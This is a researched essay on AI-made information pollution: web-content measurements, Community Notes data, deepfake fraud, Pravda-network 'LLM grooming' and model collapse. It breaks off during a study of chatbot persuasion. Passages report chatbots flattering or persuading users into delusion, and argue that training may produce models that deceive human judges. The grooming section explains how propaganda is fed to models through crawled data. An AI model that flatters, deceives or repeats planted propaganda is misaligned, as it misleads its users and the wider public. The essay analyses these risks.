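# Should AI safety work prioritise AI-made information pollution alongside longer-term risks?

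## What information pollution is, and what it would mean to prioritise it

Information pollution is content that makes an information ecosystem less reliable for everyone who uses it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The information ecosystem is the people, institutions, platforms and machines through which a society produces, checks and spreads claims, including newspapers, courts, search engines, encyclopedias and, more recently, chatbots that draw on all of these to answer questions. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made it very easy to add content to that ecosystem, including content that is false, misleading or just bad. Some researchers think people working on AI safety should prioritise this damage alongside dangers such as AI-assisted weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Others think the problem is small or that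 people in other fields should handle it.

The word "pollution" matters in the definition because it implies harm to bystanders. A factory that tips waste into a river harms people downstream who never bought anything from it. Similarly, information pollution harms people who had no dealings with the content or its maker, but who rely on the same search results, the same news or the same habit of trusting a video.

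### Where the term comes from

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, did a lot to link the idea to generative AI, though he may not have coined the phrase. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, he called such systems a "real and imminent threat to the fabric of society" in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022). He also worried early on that rings of machine-written sites, built to sell advertising, could push one another up the search rankings until users had to sift through so much rubbish that the value of web search would go to zero. Later, in *Information pollution reaches new heights*, he complained of made-up AI stories trending on X and predicted that without quick action "nobody will believe anything". Marcus credits Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, with seeing all this long before he did.

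The other common source is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 categories, one of which is "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". The description of that category is narrower than its title. It covers highly personalised AI-made misinformation that shuts people into filter bubbles, where they see only what fits their existing beliefs. Marcus, by contrast, worries about a single flood of bad information that reaches everybody. These are different mechanisms, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

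In practice, people apply the MIT category to the flood of AI content anyway. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy of AI risks from Reddit comments, and its annotators matched the MIT category to "Unlabelled AI Content Flooding and Slop" and to the manipulation of recommender systems. The category also doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an AI system is the responsible party in 50% of the Repository's pollution risks and a human in 36%. Both findings favour the broad definition, which leaves out intent and covers volume as well as personalisation.

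### Its neighbours

Misinformation is false or misleading claims, and disinformation is the part of it that people spread knowingly. *New sources of inaccuracy* uses the words in roughly this way, while *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* keeps "misinformation" for honest error. Under either usage, you can identify both by looking at the claim and perhaps the speaker. To identify information pollution, you have to look at the effect on other people. This means that true posts might cause a lot of pollution if there are enough of them, and that a false post causes none if nobody reads it.

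Slop is low-quality content made in bulk with AI and shown to people who did not ask for it. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) collects several definitions, including one from the law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, who stress that slop takes little effort to make and puts a disproportionate burden on whoever receives it. Much slop is pollution, but some of it, such as a feed of ugly AI-made kitten pictures, probably doesn't make it harder for anyone to find things out. A carefully forged court document can pollute without being slop.

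Two other problems get confused with information pollution because they also involve machines and false beliefs. One is a chatbot persuading a single person of something. The other is deception by a misaligned AI, a system that acts against the goals of its designers or users. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. A model that hid its plans from its developers would be deceiving a handful of people. That could be far worse than any amount of junk on the web, but it would not make newspapers less reliable.

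### Four test cases

AI-written articles can count as pollution even when they are accurate, provided they appear where people look and make good material harder to find. Ten thousand accurate but redundant articles do no harm on a server that nobody visits, but in a search index they can bury the original account. If they all rewrite a single source, they can also give the false impression of wide agreement. Silbey and Hartzog call the first effect flooding the field, and Solove reprints a good example from *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine. It received so many machine-written stories that its editor, Neil Clarke, had to close submissions for a time. He could easily spot the fakes, but only by reading them, and the closure kept honest writers from submitting too.

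The second case is a fraud at Arup, the British engineering and design firm. Early in 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fraudsters had made the fakes from video and audio on YouTube, and the fakes were pre-recorded and never interacted with the victim. Prakash's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first. He put his doubts aside, sent about $25.6 million in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the episode "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the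 World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), since nobody broke into the firm's systems. Greig tried to make a fake video of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing.

On its own, the Arup call is fraud rather than pollution, and the MIT catalogue has a separate category for fraud. The call was private, it had one target, and one company bore the loss. Repeated frauds of this kind do count as pollution, because each one slightly weakens the shared trust that people place in a familiar face on a screen. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have since accused three men of taking more than $129 million between 2024 and 2026 with fake chief executives and fake lawyers. The same article cites a Gartner survey in which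 36% of corporate security chiefs reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee video call within a year.

Third, suppose a chatbot flatters a user until he believes something delusional. However badly this ends for him, it is a failure of what the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls cognitive security, people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions, rather than information pollution. The distinction is less clear at scale. If a popular product agreed with tens of millions of users about whatever each of them already thought, the result would be close to the filter bubbles in the MIT definition. On the broad definition, it becomes pollution once those users bring their reinforced beliefs into public debate, and it is hard to say exactly when that happens.

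The last case contains no AI content. A politician is recorded saying something damaging and falsely claims that the recording is AI-made. The denial is disinformation, and it becomes pollution if it spreads, because it teaches listeners to distrust good evidence. It works only because listeners know that convincing fakes exist, so it is also a sign of damage already done, a small instance of the general disbelief that Marcus predicted. The case therefore counts as information pollution, but anyone who measures the problem by counting fakes will miss it.

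### AI safety and its two labels

AI safety work is the research, evaluation and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, together with the people and money behind it. Many of those people care most about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie separate this from catastrophic risk, which they define as harm to around a tenth of the world's population with recovery still possible. They also list "epistemic erosion", the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction amid AI-made content, among the risks that build up without any one system behaving badly. On a broad reading of the field, AI safety already includes information pollution. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda about extinction-level danger, holds that "AI safety"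 should cover any safety issue from AI, large or small.

The habit of sorting such concerns into "near-term" and "long-term" predates today's chatbots. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the agenda behind a 2015 open letter into short-term priorities, such as unemployment, privacy and self-driving cars, and long-term ones about machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers soon split into two camps along similar lines. By 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford, whom Baum (2016) quotes, was calling superintelligence a distraction from present problems. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* later described two "seemingly separate" communities and argued that the separation was a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the labels conflate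 four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, add that "near-term" problems like discrimination will last a long time and that "long-term" ones may cause serious harm within a decade. The labels can also imply that people concerned with near-term problems are short-sighted, and they flatter people concerned with long-term ones.

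Information pollution is a good example of this problem. It comes from systems that already exist, but its effects might last for decades. Some of these effects are easy to observe, while others are quite speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected the lasting consequences of present-day AI more than any other part of the field.

### Three things "priority" can mean

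People who say that AI safety work should prioritise information pollution may want it to get public attention in speeches, headlines and researchers' warnings to governments. They may want it to get a share of safety staff and money. Or they may want it included in developers' risk frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model exceeds a set level of risk.

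An issue can have one of these kinds of priority without the others. It can fill the newspapers while hardly any safety researchers work on it. A company could add a test for mass-produced falsehood to its framework for the cost of a few salaries. The choice matters most for staff and money, since a researcher who spends the year on content labelling can't spend it on misaligned AI. The dispute about distraction is mainly about whether public attention is scarce in the same way.

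Expert rankings of risk offer some guidance on priority. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the MIT catalogue's 24 risks in three rounds, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts ranked "false information" among the five most severe risks over the next five years if nobody takes extra precautions. That label matches the catalogue's category for false or misleading AI output better than its pollution category, which is not in the top five. The panel also gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks, which supports including information pollution in risk frameworks.

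But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as "catastrophic", a far lower bar than the loss of a tenth of humanity, and Saeri and colleagues stress that its figures are averages of people's beliefs. A severity ranking also cannot settle how to divide a budget, because that also depends on what the money would achieve.

### The case for priority, premise by premise

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

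1. The harm is already here. AI-made content is making public information less reliable now, by an amount worth caring about.
2. It grows with capability. Better and cheaper systems will do more of the same damage, or worse. Some advocates add path dependence, the case in which early conditions shape later ones so strongly that they become hard to reverse.
3. It weakens responses to larger risks. Pollution lowers epistemic security, a society's ability to form well-founded shared beliefs and act on them, even under attack. That would make it a risk factor: something that makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly.
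4. It can be reduced. Candidate remedies include provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was altered.
5. AI safety effort adds something that others do not. Journalists, platforms and election officials already work on false content, so safety researchers need a contribution of their own.

The first three premises concern how large the problem is (scale), the fourth how much of it extra effort would remove (tractability), and the fifth how little effort it already gets (neglectedness). All three are matters of degree, so a weak premise reduces the share of effort that the argument supports, but not necessarily to zero.

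Not everyone needs all five premises. Someone who cares only about existential risk can accept the first two without being persuaded, because for them the case depends on the third. Someone who would pay to reduce today's harm for its own sake can drop the third, but then has to explain why the money should come from AI safety's budget rather than from the foundations that support journalism. Anyone who wants staff and money would therefore struggle to do without the fifth premise. The case for including information pollution in developers' frameworks depends less on that premise, since a developer can change its own models in ways that no newspaper can.

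## How much harm AI-made content has done so far

The first premise, that the harm is already here, depends on several steps. Somebody has to produce the content, people have to see it, and some of them have to believe it and act differently as a result. People can also lose trust in good information because they know fakes exist, even if no fake ever fools them. Researchers have measured the production of AI content fairly well, but they have less evidence about the later steps. Many alarming claims assume that a large amount of AI content means a large amount of harm.

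### How much AI content there is

Many popular figures come from companies with something to sell, such as Pangram, which makes an AI detector, and Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent count so far, based on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to August 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. AI detectors sometimes flag human text and miss AI text, so the team estimated both kinds of error. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly all pages flagged from that period are false alarms. To estimate how much AI text the detectors miss, the team used collections of text of known origin. After correcting for both errors, the team estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had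 written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, got a much lower number from the same archive. Their study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Both teams used an open detector built by Pangram, yet their estimates differ by a factor of three, and it isn't obvious who is right. Pew doesn't correct for AI text that the detector misses, and "significant signs" of AI is probably a stricter test than any AI editing at all. It seems safest to treat the level as uncertain by a factor of about three and the upward trend as solid.

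Both figures cover the whole web, including old pages that predate chatbots. The share is higher among new pages. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took monthly samples of newly published sites from the Internet Archive and classed roughly 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although Pew Research Center warns that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these aren't a random subset. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Dolezal's team also used a Pangram detector. (The team chose the detector first, then applied for and received a grant from Pangram to use it.) Visokay and colleagues did run a second, unrelated detector on the English pages.

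AI-made text is less common elsewhere. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, in which Jenna Russell and her co-authors detected AI use in roughly 9% of articles, mostly in small local papers. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found that AI text was marginal overall. Its monthly share of long comments peaked at 8.5% in a community for teenagers and 6.3% in one for science questions, and never passed 1.3% in the politics community. The Reddit figures are getting old, and they are deliberately conservative because the team counted only texts that the detector scored as almost certainly machine-written.

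Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web got less accurate as AI text spread. They used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims from each site and recruited 50 people online to look them up. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of refuted claims, and the correlation was slightly negative. This is a weak test because it compares only 33 months. It would also miss much of what Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, calls "careless speech" in the Reuters Institute's late 2024 article *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet*. She uses the term for confident text that is subtly wrong, oversimplified or biased, and therefore hard to mark as true or false.

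Dolezal's team did find that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. This matters under the broad definition of pollution, because large numbers of upbeat rewrites can make an original hard to find, but it is far from widespread falsehood.

### The sceptics' case

The best-known case that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown is *Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 article by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier. They challenge three fears: that AI will make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

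On quantity, they point out that the internet already held far more falsehood than anybody could read. Most people see little of it because they get their news from mainstream outlets. The minority who consume a lot of it seek it out, and they already had plenty. They argue that more supply therefore makes little difference, since people have no more time to consume it. On quality, they argue that people who spread falsehoods could already fake a photo with ordinary software or put a false caption on a real one. Many do neither, because their audience isn't picky. On tailoring, they note that the evidence that targeted political messages are powerful is weak, and that even a perfectly tailored message still has to reach its target. Fact-checkers and journalists can also use the same tools.

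The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar case about AI disinformation and democracy. He thinks political persuasion is hard in general, because people weigh a message against what they already believe and how much they trust the sender. They also choose media that suit their existing views, so propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it. He also argues that established institutions will have AI at least as good as the AI used by people trying to undermine them.

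To illustrate the point about demand with invented numbers, suppose 2 in every 100 items in circulation are false, and AI multiplies the false ones by ten while the number of true ones stays the same. There are then 20 false items and 98 true ones, so about 17% of the supply is false. For someone who reads at random, the false share of their reading rises from 2% to about 17%, but hardly anyone reads that way. For someone who takes only a tenth of their reading at random, and the rest from outlets that publish nothing false, it rises from 0.2% to about 1.7%.

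This helps the sceptics, but less than it first seems to. The false share has grown about eight and a half times for both readers, so good habits keep it low without slowing its growth. The protection also depends on the careful reader keeping her habits and her outlets staying reliable. If some new product raised her random reading from a tenth of the total to three tenths, about 5% of what she reads would be false. If instead her reliable outlets started getting 1% of their items wrong, her false share would rise from the original 1.7% to 2.6%. So the sceptics' case depends on how people come across information, which may have changed since 2023.

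### What people see

Visokay and colleagues also compared the prevalence of AI text across sites sorted by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites that link to a given site. In the top tier, which consists of several hundred sites such as Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. In the bottom tier, which includes the sites of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, the share was 27.5%. The two lowest tiers account for almost four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. About 6% of pages on American government and university domains contained AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com domains.

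That is roughly what the sceptics would predict, since AI text is concentrated where the fewest people go. But the effect is smaller than one might expect. A rough calculation from the team's figures suggests that someone clicking links at random would find AI text on 16% to 21% of pages, compared with 24% for someone choosing pages at random. Real readers are much more selective than random clickers, so their figure is presumably lower still. The presence of AI text also doesn't mean that a page is wrong.

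A lot of AI slop probably has no readers. David Caswell, a consultant who builds AI products for newsrooms, told the Reuters Institute that he expects a "vast underbelly of AI crap that very few people ever see", much as spam filters hide most junk email. Tony Stubblebine, the chief executive of the blogging platform Medium, said that most of the detectable AI stories in the Medium feeds in question already had zero views. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 AI-generated news sites in its first search in 2023 and had more than a thousand on its list by late 2024, but it doesn't track how many people read them.

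Some of their stories do reach people who never visit the sites, though. In 2023, one of the sites NewsGuard identified claimed that the psychiatrist of Israel's prime minister had killed himself. The psychiatrist doesn't seem to have existed, but social media users shared the story widely and Iranian state television covered it. A site with few readers can therefore still do damage that a count of its visitors would miss.

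Data from the social network X suggest that people do see AI fakes. X users can write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 notes on misleading images and videos up to January 2026, and the posts they referred to. AI-generated items made up 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. They were over-represented among the 1% of posts with the most engagement, by a factor of 1.56 for images and 1.25 for videos. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts of all kinds from January 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 7.3% involved AI, and those posts got about 12% more impressions than other misleading posts after adjustment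 for the account, topic and type of media.

So the AI fakes that users catch get disproportionate attention. AI content competes rather well for attention, though attention may be limited, as the sceptics hold. But the sceptics were clearly right about cheap fakes. Real pictures and clips with misleading captions made up 60.2% of the images and 75.6% of the videos in the collection by Chrysidis and colleagues, and a false caption costs nothing to write.

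Neither dataset is a good measure of total volume, because both contain only posts that users noticed and wrote notes on. They miss fakes good enough to fool everybody and fakes that nobody cared about. The 7.3% and 16.3% figures also don't show a trend, because the first includes text posts and counts only notes that raters found helpful. But within their own data, Chrysidis and colleagues find that AI-generated items have risen steadily, with jumps around the release of new image and video generators.

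### When a chatbot does the reading

The demand-side argument depends on people choosing their own sources, but software increasingly chooses for them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% of American adults said in February 2026 that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone who trusts only a handful of newspapers may still read a summary whose sources she didn't pick and may not check. In the worked example, this would move some of her reading out of the reliable nine tenths without her noticing.

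The harm from AI news summaries depends on how good they are. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing, and major accuracy problems in 20%. No decent newspaper would tolerate such high error rates, but the right comparison is with whatever the user would have read instead, which the audit didn't measure. Assistants have also changed a lot since then.

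Somebody could also feed content to the assistants on purpose, which is called "LLM grooming" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). The standard example is the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual language model, summarises the case because the model's developers wanted to keep the network's sites out of their training data. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a coordinated system of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in multiple languages. Investigators later found that the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its operators seemed to have little interest in human readers, and the investigators inferred that the main target was training data.

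Grooming would work roughly like this:

1. The operators publish the same claims over and over, on many domains and in many languages. The sites don't need to attract anyone, as long as crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and AI developers, can find them.
2. Crawlers collect the pages. Some end up in the text that developers train new models on, and some in the search indexes that chatbots consult when they look things up.
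3. Other sources may pick up the claims, which makes them look better supported. *SWARM* (2026), a paper on Russian propaganda in search results, cites an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab from March 2025 with the title "Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X".
4. A user asks about the topic. The chatbot either reproduces the claim from its training or finds a Pravda page through a live search and repeats it, perhaps with a link that makes the answer look well sourced.

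In the last step, retrieved documents can lend authority to a conclusion they don't support. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call this "legitimacy laundering" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*.

NewsGuard tested 10 leading chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated false narratives from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. But it built its questions around claims the network was already pushing, and some of the questions were leading. The result measures how chatbots respond when someone asks about a Pravda story, which few users do.

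A smaller academic test got very different results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) questioned four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated Kremlin disinformation and about 8% referred to Pravda sites. These references tended to appear in answers to obscure questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers conclude that gaps in good coverage explain the results better than successful grooming does.

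Both findings can be true. If a propaganda site is the only one to have written about some event, a chatbot that searches the web will find it, whether or not 189 sister sites repeat the story. This explanation fits live web search much better than it fits propaganda absorbed during training, for which there is very little public evidence. It also suggests that the network's volume matters less than people fear, and that the danger is greatest in small languages and on minor local stories. The closure of local newspapers is probably a bigger part of the problem than the network's 3.6 million articles.

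### Model collapse and retrieval collapse

Two further worries concern AI systems that repeatedly use the output of other AI systems. The first is model collapse. If developers train a model on text from earlier models, the new one tends to lose rare facts and unusual phrasings, because its predecessors produced those less often than people do. After a few rounds of this, the output drifts towards a bland average, and eventually towards nonsense. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in the laboratory in 2024 by training several generations of language models, each on the output of the one before.

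That experiment was a rather harsh test, since each generation of models saw little or no fresh human writing. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models hold up much better if the AI text is added to the original human text instead of replacing it. This is closer to what developers do, since they keep their old archives and filter what they add. *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, describes filtering out Russian propaganda. Kasneci and Kasneci say that the severity and timing of model collapse depend on access to fresh, curated human text. The wider loop they describe, in which synthetic content degrades the information environment and then weakens oversight, is a hypothesis, and they don't estimate its size.

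Researchers have observed the precondition for model collapse outside the laboratory. A lot of new web text comes from AI, and Dolezal and colleagues found it to be more uniform than human text. They think this makes collapse an "empirical concern" for future training runs, but they leave open whether a mixture of many different models degrades the way a single line of models does. That seems fair, but nobody has publicly shown that a major commercial model got worse because it was trained on AI text.

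Retrieval collapse is the equivalent problem for search. AI-written pages, often made to rank well, fill the results for a query and push out the original sources they paraphrase. A chatbot that searches the web then reads five versions of the same page. Its answers might stay accurate at first, which makes the problem hard to spot. But when the shared source turns out to be wrong, the results contain nothing independent to contradict it. Gary Marcus feared something close to this when he predicted that junk sites would ruin web search.

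The evidence from real search engines is patchy. Visokay and colleagues found the least AI text on well-linked sites, which is mildly reassuring because links from important sites are a classic signal for ranking pages. But even in their top tier of sites, AI text rose from almost nothing to 11.6% in under four years. The effects researchers have measured so far are too mild to call collapse, and might be better described as dilution.

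### What people believe and do

People who see a fake don't necessarily believe it. Drolsbach and colleagues had a language model rate how believable each misleading post was, and it put 77% of the AI-generated posts in the lowest category, compared with 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts were also nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, and many were probably closer to jokes than to propaganda. Ratings from ordinary readers would be better, but the team checked the model's ratings against those of three trained people, who mostly agreed with it.

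Findings by Chrysidis and colleagues support the same conclusion. AI-generated posts drew likes more than replies and reposts, which isn't how people usually react to shocking news. When an AI-generated video had notes, raters reached agreement in 36% of cases, compared with about 30% for other misleading videos. However, the first note on an AI-generated video took a median of 11.3 hours to appear, compared with 9.1 hours for a miscaptioned clip, and a post can spread widely in that time. Newer fakes may also be harder to recognise. The same team found that automated detectors got steadily worse at telling AI images from real ones as image generators improved.

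All of this evidence concerns content that people scroll past. Experiments in which an AI argues with someone in conversation find larger effects on belief, but they are better evidence about how the problem may develop than about the harm done so far.

Evidence that behaviour has changed comes mostly from single cases. Some are serious, like the fake video call at Arup, and others are only silly. In October 2024, thousands of people turned up in the centre of Dublin for a nonexistent Halloween parade that an AI-generated website had promoted. The Reuters Institute also describes BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong-based site that used a chatbot in producing its stories. The site illustrated a report on a sexual misconduct trial with a photograph of Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster who had nothing to do with the case, and he sued for defamation. Cases like these prove that the whole chain from production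 to harm can happen, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

The few studies with a proper comparison group give less cause for alarm. One fear is that people will stop asking one another for help once a chatbot can answer, and that the forums where much good information starts will decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities devoted to information with 90 hobby communities of similar size over the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts in the information communities did not fall more than earlier trends would predict. AI-written posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more there than in the hobby communities. The study covers a period when most people had barely tried a chatbot, so it is poor evidence about 2026.

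People expected AI-made content to do the most harm in elections, especially in 2024, when an unusually large number of countries voted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that about half of the 78 uses of AI they studied from that year's elections were not meant to deceive anyone. Some campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for instance. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that content similar to the deceptive half could have been made cheaply without AI. In the data from X, which cover that year's American campaign, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts were less often about politics than other misleading posts were (39% against 47%).

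None of these studies measured votes, which would be very hard to do because an election can turn on a few thousand people, too small an effect for a survey to detect. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, lists synthetic outreach to voters among the harms that have already occurred, and warns that public records of these harms are incomplete because many victims never report them. Still, if AI fakes had swung voters on the scale that many people predicted, somebody would probably have found some evidence by now. The record on elections up to 2024 supports the sceptics' view.

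### Losing trust in what is real

Ferrara thinks the bigger danger is that people stop believing good evidence, as when a politician disowns a genuine recording. Everyone else then has to spend more time and money establishing what happened, which he calls an "epistemic tax". He argues from cases and incentives and doesn't measure the tax. The sceptics' case does little to weaken his argument, because people constantly hear about fakes, and that can be enough to make them doubt good evidence even if they never see or believe a fake themselves.

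Experiments suggest that warning people about deepfakes can make them distrust real videos. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning didn't make people any better at spotting manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think that the videos were fake, including the real ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to address information pollution by raising public awareness, including some of the researchers who want to prioritise it.

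Something similar seems to be happening outside the laboratory on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members try to work out whether pictures and videos are AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that the odds of the community misjudging a real post as AI-made rose by about 16% a month. Its odds of catching actual AI posts rose at about the same rate, although that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Members were saying "AI" more often without getting better at telling the two apart. People who join a forum to hunt for fakes are not typical, so the pace may be much slower among the general public.

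If a larger share of videos is fake, viewers should doubt more of them, so a fall in trust might only show that people are paying attention. It does harm when people become more suspicious than the facts justify, and there are signs of that. Most of the American adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed believed they were running into more factual errors as AI text spread, but the team's own check of the web did not confirm this. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, report a related finding by Nakano and others that people generally trust a text less once its author discloses the use of AI. If readers trust every disclosed text less, whatever its quality, honest authors have a reason not to disclose.

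An AI detector's score can also be enough to cast doubt on people who may have done nothing wrong. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after giving the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have not announced a conclusion.

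The best evidence on politicians who dismiss true stories as fake is *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five survey experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, together with made-up responses from the politicians involved. When the reports were written, politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video, and it did not reduce their general trust in the media. But the team collected its data before anyone with a phone could generate a realistic video from a sentence of text, so the result may well be different today.

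## Whether today's harm is an early form of a larger one

If AI-made content has done only modest harm so far, the case for prioritising the problem depends more on the second premise, that the harm will grow as AI improves and lead to severe risk. Jacob Steinhardt's *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for this premise. But his concern is cognitive security rather than junk websites or polluted search results, so even if he is right, the case for tackling slop could still fail.

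### Steinhardt's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI already weakens people's control over what they believe and do. Language models match humans at political persuasion, and extra training makes them better at it. Some users have developed delusions after long chatbot conversations, including people with no history of mental illness, and children have killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them to. Scammers impersonate bosses, as in the Arup call, or clone the voice of a relative in trouble.
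2. Most of the victims so far were already vulnerable, but there are exceptions. The Arup employee was an ordinary finance professional, and "AI psychosis" seems to have affected a respected investor in OpenAI. Steinhardt expects more people to become vulnerable as systems improve, and in the worst case everyone.
3. Powerful groups have reasons to exploit this. Governments may want to control their citizens, developers want people to keep using their products, and advertisers want sales.
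4. Society needs much the same institutions to deal with the present harms and the existential ones, above all strong and independent testing of AI systems. An AI that can exploit adults can exploit children too.

Steinhardt also thinks the technology itself leads in this direction. In an earlier essay, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, he argued that any ability that improves a model's results in training is likely to appear eventually. If fooling or flattering a human judge raises the score, training will tend to produce models that do so once they are capable of it. Chatbots also get a lot of practice, since Steinhardt calculates that 2.5 billion short messages contain about as many words as one person speaks in 4,500 years.

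The fourth step connects present harm to existential risk, and it is weaker than it looks. The inference from adults to children only works in one direction. A test showing that a chatbot can't talk a fourteen-year-old into hurting herself doesn't show that a later system couldn't talk a security engineer into handing over a password. The two problems do share trained staff, legal access to models and the habit of testing before release. Those are worth having, but they don't make one harm an early form of the other. (Steinhardt also expects child-safety campaigners to be useful political allies, which is a separate argument.)

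The claim that people will become more vulnerable as AI improves is easier to check. There isn't much experimental evidence on delusions or impersonation, but there is now a lot on persuasion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study so far, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. Averaged across set-ups, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

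Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, added about 1.6 points. If developers quadrupled their compute every year, persuasiveness would rise by roughly one point a year. Among models that AI companies had tuned with their own undisclosed methods, the team found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

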